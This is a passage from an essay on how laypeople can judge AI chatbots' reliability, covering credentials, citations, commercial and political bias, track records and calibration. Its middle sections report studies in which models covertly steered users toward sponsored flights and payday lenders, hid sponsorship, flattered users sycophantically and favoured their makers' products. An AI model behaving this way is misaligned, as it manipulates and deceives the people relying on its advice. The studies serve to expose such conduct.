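An earlier Utah pilot led to a dispute over whether the right people were appraising the AI. In that pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. The state's licensing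 division and AI policy office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026) noted in their reply that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The board has since formed a working group on AI, and the state now presents proposals to it before approving a pilot.

The state has also tightened Doctronic's test. Originally, the system could become eligible for lighter review once it had filled 250 prescriptions of any kind. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, it must now fill 250 within each group of medications before that group can move to lighter review. Good results with one group can therefore no longer count as evidence of the AI's skill with another.

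Utah can withdraw its permission more easily than a licensing board can usually strike off a physician, because it can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. A severe adverse event also returns the system to full physician review. The state says an agreement is neither a licence to practise nor an endorsement, and patients keep the right to sue for malpractice. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, so a patient who uses the app still relies partly on a human credential.

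State approval doesn't show that the system meets federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

Utah's agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. Someone who hears that the state lets an AI prescribe acne cream learns almost nothing about whether chatbot A is right about a supplement, even if both systems use the same underlying model. Nolla's system asks every patient a fixed set of questions and can give only a few answers, while a user can ask chatbot A anything and leave out whatever they like. DuVall credited language models with the approval of experts because experts can check their answers. The Utah pilot shows how much checking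 even one narrow kind of answer needs.

### Authority borrowed from cited sources

A chatbot without credentials can cite sources that have them, such as a medical journal or a national health service. This differs from holding a credential, because the journal has not assessed the chatbot the way a university assesses a student before awarding a degree. The journal's reputation supports the chatbot's answer only if the cited article exists and contains what the chatbot attributes to it.

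People seem to give citations some weight without checking them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address on mouseover. Some of those who saw citations got addresses from a web search on the answer, and the rest got random addresses from searches on earlier participants' questions.

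Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They looked at a citation's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Those who looked tended to trust the answer less. The address may have disappointed them, or people may look more often when they already have doubts.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence is less direct than that suggests. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and participants who had looked at a random address rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. However, a citation's number looks the same on the screen whether its address is relevant or random, so people who never moved the mouse over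 it could not have known the difference. It is therefore plausible that random citations raised their trust as much as relevant ones did.

Even the relevant citations in this experiment were poor evidence that an answer was right. The chatbot wrote its answer before the search, so the cited pages played no part in it. Every answer in the citation groups also received citations, whether it was right or wrong, so the citations raised people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Ding and colleagues did not measure the answers' accuracy, so the experiment shows how people respond to citations but not how often cited answers are right.

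Many chatbots now search the web first and write their answers from the pages they find, so their citations are more likely to be relevant. A chatbot can still misreport a page or choose a bad one. The person with the supplement can judge the choice of page without knowing any pharmacology, because a medicines regulator is usually a better source on drug interactions than a shop that sells the supplement.

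## Judging by interests and biases

A shop that sells a supplement has a reason to call it safe, whereas a medicines regulator earns nothing from the sale. Goldman takes it as common sense that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for choosing, the novice is justified in trusting the rival more. A biased expert may still be sincere. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has to testify strongly in each case to win more work, and this can distort her opinion.

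### What funding does to conclusions

As evidence, Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable to the drug in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose the nonprofit studies were all correct and the companies studied equally good drugs. Then 62 drugs in every 100 deserve a favourable report, but company-sponsored studies give one to 95. At most 62 of those 95 reports are right, or 65%, so a favourable report from a company barely raises the chance that a drug deserves one above the original 62%. An unfavourable report is much more informative, because the company would have preferred the opposite result. These assumptions may be too harsh on the companies, which might drop weak drugs early and pay only for studies of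 promising ones. The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to bias.

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. But when both experts have interests at stake, these help the novice choose between them only if they clearly differ. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is a more serious problem, because it is harder to see and makes agreement among the field's experts less informative. A field that excludes certain viewpoints may miss some of the relevant evidence. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Critics from another field may point this out, but a novice can hardly tell whether they are right.

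A chatbot has no income or career, but the people who build, own and operate it do. Its answers may serve a company's commercial interests or the political interests of an owner or a government. Training may also have taught it to please whoever is asking, and the text it was trained on may have given it a slant that serves nobody in particular.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connects the decision to a search for new revenue before a possible stock market listing. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* mentions reports, a month before the announcement, that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content in their answers.

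OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are always separate from the answer and clearly labelled, and that advertisers cannot see conversations. The company also says it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

The test began in the United States in February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with before. During the test it kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, so a question about a supplement should not have produced one. Ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October,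 ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Users can check whether an ad is labeled, but not whether the answer above it would have been the same without advertisers. They have only OpenAI's word that it would, and OpenAI sells the ads. OpenAI has a reason to keep its word, since users might leave if they caught it breaking it. Outsiders could look for signs of influence by asking the same questions on plans with and without ads, if both plans use the same model.

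In September OpenAI also began testing chatbots sponsored by advertisers, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with one, and every answer in that conversation comes from a source with an interest in the sale.

### What chatbots recommend when a sponsor pays

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how models handle such an interest. They asked 23 models to help a user book a flight, with hidden operator instructions that encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

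In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so a user who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on two of the same models and ten others. The two retested models recommended the sponsored flight 53% of the time and the ten others 47%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 0% and 1%. The exact rates deserve some caution, since a first attempt produced a rate of 4.7% because the grading model ran out of space before giving its verdict.

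A comparison table works well for flights because anyone can see which price is lower. It would help less with the supplement because the same chatbot would supply the safety entries, and the user could not check them. Maier and colleagues also instructed models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe money troubles. The models promoted the lenders in at least 96% of replies. The researchers do not expect price-comparison sites or better-informed users to solve that problem.

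*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how sponsorship affects people's choices. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants could report any bias they had noticed and name the books they thought the system had promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

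| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding that it was doing so | 41% | 10% |

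The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This predicted people's choices better than praise did, so a user looking for exaggerated praise could miss the more important sign. People may be more careful when choosing a drug than an e-book because the stakes are higher, but a caveat about a drug is also harder to check than one about a novel.

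### Models that favour their own makers

A model may favour its developer's products even when nobody has paid for a recommendation. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji gave models lists of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked them to write one of two chatbot names after each word. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its choices. When the researchers used the same model through OpenAI's interface for programmers, where it had no instructions stating which model it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

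The researchers then told GPT-4o through that interface that it was ChatGPT, and the preference returned, at 94%. When they said it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini's name almost every time. The preference evidently depended on the identity in the model's instructions, not just on a fixed opinion about which product is better. Models also favoured their own companies and chief executives, and the effect extended to evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies.

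These results don't show that OpenAI wanted its model to behave this way, but a novice still has reason to discount the model's preference. They have the same reason to discount an employee's praise for their employer, whether or not the employer asked for it. So someone choosing between chatbots A and B should not ask A which is better.

### Owners and governments

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clear case of an owner's views affecting answers. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated Press story, describes Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations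 in its answer to a question about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

Simon Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked the chatbot Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok's log recorded a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question, and Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked instead whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and set out the arguments on both sides.

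Grok's hidden instructions, which it would repeat on request, did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and so searched for his views when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If this account is right, an owner's views can influence a chatbot's answers without anyone having planned it. Users found out because Grok displayed its searches, which would not have revealed the influence if the owner's views had instead shaped the choice of training examples.

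There is less direct evidence about governments. *POW* (2025) describes earlier research in which American models often aligned with progressive values, while the international and domestic versions of Chinese models differed. State pressure could explain that difference, but so could developers' efforts to suit two audiences.

### Slants that serve nobody in particular

Researchers often measure a model's political slant by having it answer a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test, which scores answers from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), all the models tested scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *POW* cites a 2024 analysis by David Rozado that found 23 of 24 models left of centre. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven models in 14 languages, found that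 larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. However, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) mentions research in which models took left-wing positions on some topics and right-wing positions on others.

*The Hidden Bias* suggests that the slant probably comes from training text, much of which reflects the dominant views in Western online sources. If so, a novice who asks who profits from the answer will not find anyone. This resembles Goldman's case of a bias shared by a whole field, and a second chatbot may well have the same slant. Similarly, if sellers wrote most of the web pages about the supplement, a model might learn to describe it favourably even though no seller had paid for that.

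Many questions on political questionnaires have no correct answer, and the midpoint of the scale does not mark the truth. A left-leaning score therefore shows only that a model's errors on politically charged questions might tend in one direction, not that its factual answers are wrong. It also doesn't show whether anyone intended the slant. Rozado shifted models' answers by training them further on politically aligned text, and a developer could do the same.

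Readers seem better at noticing political slant than sponsorship. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which people perceived a leftward slant in models' answers on American topics and preferred more neutral ones. Political slant may be easier to notice because many people know what left-wing and right-wing positions sound like, but few know what an impartial answer about a drug would contain.

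### Telling users what they want to hear

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared how 11 AI models and people answered requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault.

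In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The researchers point out that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy if it keeps people coming back, and that training on users' ratings can increase it. A company's commercial interest may therefore partly explain why its chatbot flatters users.

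Sycophancy has no exact parallel among the interests that Goldman discusses. If a manufacturer pays a pharmacist to promote a brand, the pharmacist has a reason to recommend it to every customer. Two customers who compare notes may notice the pattern, and anyone who knows about the payment knows which recommendation to discount. A sycophantic chatbot's bias depends on the user. Someone who hopes the supplement is safe and someone who fears it is not may each be told they are right. If they compare notes, they will learn that the answers differ, but not which one is correct.

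Human experts can flatter too, as when a doctor gives in to an insistent patient. But the experts in Goldman's courtroom give the same testimony to the whole jury, while a chatbot answers each user in private. A chatbot's commercial bias can also depend on the user. In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored option 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to users who seemed poor.

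A user who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy should give less weight to its agreement. Suppose a chatbot would answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly if it ignored the user's opinion, but on a random 30% of questions it repeats whatever the user seems to believe. If the user's own guesses are right half the time, the chatbot will agree with 86% of the right guesses and 44% of the wrong ones. Its agreement should then raise the user's confidence in a guess from 50% to only 66%, whereas agreement from a chatbot that isn't sycophantic should raise it to 80%. Disagreement from either chatbot should lower the user's confidence to 20%.

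Better still, the person with the supplement can ask whether the combination is safe without saying what they hope to hear, so the chatbot has no opinion to agree with. They can also ask again in a new conversation and hint that they hope to hear the opposite. If the answer changes with the hint, it is no evidence about the supplement. This test works only if the chatbot doesn't remember the first conversation.

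### What disclosure achieves

People can use Goldman's principle only if they know about the interest, but disclosing it had little effect in the book experiment. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 56% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not take them into account when they judged the chatbot's advice.

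Participants' choices after the experiment support this. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and could change their minds once the researchers had explained the promotion. In the group that had seen labels throughout, the share who kept the book fell by 5 percentage points after the explanation, about as much as in the groups that had seen none. People in the labelled group already knew which books were sponsored, but they learned from the explanation that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, which the labels may not have made clear.

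Companies also have a reason to make labels inconspicuous. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that a label may make an ad inside an answer read less smoothly and seem intrusive. Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals and having independent auditors check chatbots' hidden instructions. OpenAI promises that kind of separation, but an audit would give users better evidence of it.

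### Whether one answer gives the bias away

Failing to notice bias is very weak evidence that there is none. In the book experiment, 22% of people who talked to a persuading chatbot reported bias. The published figures imply that about 10% did so when the chatbot described all books neutrally. Someone who initially thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be persuading them or neutral, and then notices no bias, should still put the chance of persuasion at 46%, or at 49% if the chatbot might be hiding its efforts.

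The quality of an answer does little to reveal bias either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks. Wu and colleagues could measure the models' preference for sponsors because they repeated each test 100 times and chose the sponsors at random. A user who asks once sees only one recommendation, and a sponsored product may be the best one.

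Users are therefore more likely to learn about interests from facts outside the answer, such as who runs the chatbot and what else that company sells. Chatbot A's answer was that the supplement is safe, and B's was that it is not. If A is the assistant on the website of a shop that sells the supplement, the person has a reason to side with B. If the shop runs B instead, B's warning deserves extra weight because it may lose the shop a sale.

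## Judging by past answers

Someone who learns that a shop runs chatbot A can guess which way the chatbot's errors may lean, but not how often it makes them. A source's past answers can show its error rate, and Goldman thinks they may be the best evidence a novice can get. The obvious objection is that a novice does not know the right answers, and so cannot count how often an expert has been right.

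### How a novice can mark an expert's answers

Goldman replies that novices can check some answers later, by seeing whether an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe occurs or whether a repair works. Some faults and illnesses go away without treatment, so novices may need a comparison. Goldman's test is whether a treated system recovers faster than untreated ones.

An expert could also be right by luck. Goldman answers that many of the questions people ask experts have too many possible answers for a lucky guess to be likely. A patient in effect asks a doctor which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that would work among indefinitely many that would not. Picking the one right medicine out of 10,000 at random is about as unlikely as correctly guessing 13 yes-or-no answers in a row. Whether a supplement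 is safe is close to a yes-or-no question, so getting it right once is weak evidence of expertise.

The checked records of a few experts can also give non-experts reason to trust many other people. Goldman thinks it plausible that people trained by proven experts have similar knowledge and methods to their trainers. Proven experts can also act as meta-experts by vouching for colleagues they did not train.

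### Magnus on where reliability stops

People often test a source on the part of a topic they already know, and if it does well, they trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though AI researchers use that word for how well a source's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Magnus thinks the method works for people because it would be a coincidence if a person's reliability ended exactly where the listener's knowledge does. He argues that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is weak evidence of what it will produce next.

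His example is again the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When he asked ChatGPT directly about the thesis, it said it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed related topic, the answer could be quite good, but ChatGPT then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A user who knew about inductive risk and tested the chatbot on it would have started to trust it just as its answers became unreliable. The example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 from its release through 2023, so it cannot show how current chatbots behave.

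The argument is still worth taking seriously, because what a novice can check and what a model has learned both depend on how much people have written about a subject. Only a handful of papers, for example, use the name of Magnus's thesis. Similarly, a user could test chatbot A on the drug interactions listed in a medicine's leaflet, but its training text is most likely to cover those same interactions. A might then fail on an obscure supplement because little has been written about it, which is also why the user can't check that answer. Searching the web helps a chatbot only if someone has published the answer.

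### Uneven ability in current models

The best recent test of Magnus's claim is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It gave 18 models 544 short problems that people can solve without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The problems came in groups of four versions that differed only in details such as names or layout. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged only 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

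Failure on one version predicted failure on the others only weakly. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four versions. In those groups, a user who checked only the other three versions would have seen no failures.

The tasks that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. In the same research, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among those the models got wrong most often. Across 19 categories, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64. A chatbot may therefore be good at questions people find hard and still fail ones they find easy.

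These results support Magnus's view that failures are hard to predict, but they don't show that current chatbots are generally unreliable. Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text-only groups of problems, the nine best models got every try right 83–97% of the time. Individual people were right on 90.8% of the problems they tried, less often than the best models.

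Visual tasks have produced even larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting tangled loops, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Uneven performance on text matters more to someone asking about a supplement. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do poorly at recognising examples of it, which anyone who understood the definition would find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had overlooked a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model might similarly overlook a user's kidney disease and give the usual answer about a supplement.

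*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain why an average score can mislead users. The pylons are questions that a model can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model has to estimate, and its errors are largest in the middle of long spans. Suppose half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span under their feet averages 6.8 metres. If the pylons are placed at random, the span at a randomly chosen point is, on average, twice as long as the average span.

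Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans thinks this helps to explain why surprising failures persist even as models improve. The argument assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along the bridge. People who mostly ask about well-documented subjects will encounter the gaps less often than someone with a rare combination of drug, supplement and illness.

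### How many answers to check

Suppose a user checks 20 of chatbot A's answers and all of them are right. A chatbot with accuracy *p* gets *n* independent questions right in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 questions, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 86%, so the user can be 95% confident only that the chatbot's accuracy is above about 86%. That figure is a floor. If every level of accuracy seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next answer is right is 21 in 22, or about 95%. But a user who wants to rule out an accuracy of 95% or less needs 59 right answers in a row, and a single mistake raises the number considerably:

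| Accuracy to rule out, with 95% confidence | Answers needed if all are right | Answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or less | 14 | 22 |
| 90% or less | 29 | 46 |
| 95% or less | 59 | 93 |
| 99% or less | 299 | 473 |

Choosing between two chatbots takes even more checking. If chatbot A answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and chatbot B answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 14% of questions, and A will be right in 68% of those cases. The user would have to check both chatbots' answers to more than 400 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that A is better.

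These numbers apply only if the next question is of the same kind as the checked ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on questions about financial documents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it was right 24 times out of 24 on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but 14 times out of 21 on questions that needed five. The other five models also had perfect scores on the simplest questions, and scored between 55% and 86% on the hardest. There were only eight questions of the simplest kind and seven of the hardest, each asked up to three times, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. Even so, the drop is large enough to worry someone whose question involves a drug, a dose, a supplement and an illness.

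The numbers also hold only if the model stays the same. Someone who checks one answer a week needs more than a year to collect 59. Of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' November results, 16 came out after the team finished writing its problems in late July 2026. Even the same version can behave differently when it reasons less before answering. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models lost 18 to 20 percentage points on the measure that requires every try to succeed.

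A new version from the same company is the nearest parallel to Goldman's trainees, and it will often be better than the old one. Anthropic's Claude Fable, for example, rose from 50% to 74% on this measure between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But the old version's record does not show which of its strengths the new one has kept, so a user who relied on the old version for one kind of question would have to test the new one on that kind.

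### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, computers can now do much of the checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

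This is close to an ideal record in Goldman's sense. Nobody could guess such a proof, and someone with enough computing power can rerun the check without following the argument. They still have to know that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra worked on open problems about the geometry of curved spaces, and two of its answers passed the check only because the researchers had left conditions out of their versions of the questions. One version let a certain number be zero, which made an equation impose no real condition. For some of its other proofs, Lean checked the main argument but took a few geometric facts as given.

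Readers also can't tell from a celebrated proof how often the same kind of system fails. ChatGPT solved nine of 87 clearly stated problems that were still open, so readers who heard only about those nine would have had a very misleading record of its performance.

A system that could only repeat what people had written could not have helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is evidence that not all language models are like Max, who gets his mathematics from a friend. But it is very weak evidence about the supplement, as it would be if a human mathematician had found the proof. In mathematics, a model can make many attempts and discard those that fail the check, but no program can check whether a supplement is safe with a drug. Nor can good reasoning make up for a missing clinical trial or a missing fact about the patient.

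### What people infer from a right answer

Users seldom collect 59 answers before they form an opinion of a chatbot. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

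For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. It predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to change people's minds than a right one. People sometimes generalised in ways that made sense for a human but failed for the model they were judging. For example, those who saw Llama 2 correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

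Judging a model by its past answers can make a better model worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model correctly answers every question that the first does, and more. But its users may conclude that it can do all mathematics and rely on it for single-variable calculus, which it gets wrong. Users of the first model would rely on it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

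The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, but worst for a cautious user who requires 99% confidence. The models differed little for the cautious user, with all eight scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt answers that are in fact wrong. The scores imply that people would have given wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right, for both the best and the worst model. The main problem was that people could hardly predict when any model would fail.

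The models date from 2023, and people may have learned since then. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a similar mistake at about the same time in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), they found that people project human difficulty onto AI, expecting it to succeed at what people find easy. The negative correlation that Kelly and colleagues found suggests that human difficulty is still a poor guide to AI performance, at least on problems chosen because models had failed them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) notes that it remains hard to predict what models will fail at and why.

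### Forecasts and stated confidence

Forecasts are a good way to build a record because they can be checked later, and the outcomes cannot have been in the model's training text. The problems that Khaitan and colleagues studied provide a small record of this kind. On August 12, 2026, before trying to solve them, ChatGPT estimated its chance of success on each. The forecasts averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The attempts ended on September 1.

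| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. ChatGPT scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. Its forecasts still helped to rank the problems. When a problem it solved was paired at random with one it failed, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time, counting ties as half. ChatGPT had picked the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or more, and such a selection tends to include many overestimates. The forecasts concerned only its own success, so they are weak evidence of its skill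 at forecasting other events.

On ordinary questions, stated confidence is often closer to accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models, all now old, were right 79% of the time and stated an average confidence of 88%. They were too confident on hard sets of questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people also tend to be. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die. When a guess had to be within a year of the truth, their average confidence was 34%, though the real chance was under 10%. Across the whole test, confidence matched accuracy much more closely for models that reason before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models.

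ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having seen some particular object or event. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a person who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its score was the same as the winner's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it cannot separate the two completely.

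A model that is always confident can seem well calibrated on easy questions. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time on a quiz about reading charts, and its average stated confidence was 98 out of 100. On the harder questions about documents, it was right about 82% of the time, but its confidence stayed at about 98. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents.

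Most users never see a numerical confidence rating unless they ask for one, so they have to go by the wording of the answer. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not count how often the models did this in correct answers, so it is unclear whether a hedge from any of them is a useful warning.

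Users can test a chatbot's stated confidence themselves, which takes less work than proving that the chatbot is accurate. Suppose they check 20 answers, each given with 98% confidence. If that confidence is justified, there is less than a 1% chance that three or more are wrong. A chatbot that is right only 82% of the time has about a 73% chance of making that many mistakes. This test has the same limits as any other record, and using only easy questions would not have revealed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

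Good calibration would be very useful to a novice. Gans compares it to seeing the pylons of a bridge, which lets a walker use the short spans and avoid the long ones, so even a bridge too dangerous to cross blindfolded is worth having. But if chatbot A states 95% confidence that the supplement is safe and chatbot B states 80% confidence that it is not, the person should not simply follow A, because the same number may mean different things from different chatbots, and B's 80% may be better evidence than A's 95%.

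### When everyone follows the best record

Even an accurate record can mislead if people use it too early. If two chatbots are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that one will be ahead by luck after ten questions. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to study how such luck can affect a community of scientists.

Each simulated scientist tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, they toss it once, update their opinion with some error, and predict the next toss. Everyone can see how accurate the others' past predictions were. In one version of the simulation, the scientists use these records only to rate one another. In another, most of them also move their opinions towards those of the scientists with the best records.

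The second community's opinions were less accurate on average than the first's, even though its weaker members could learn from its stronger ones. A scientist's standing among colleagues was also a much poorer sign of accuracy. Some scientists had good early records because they had been lucky, and their mistakes spread. Opinions then became so similar that further predictions could hardly show who was more accurate.

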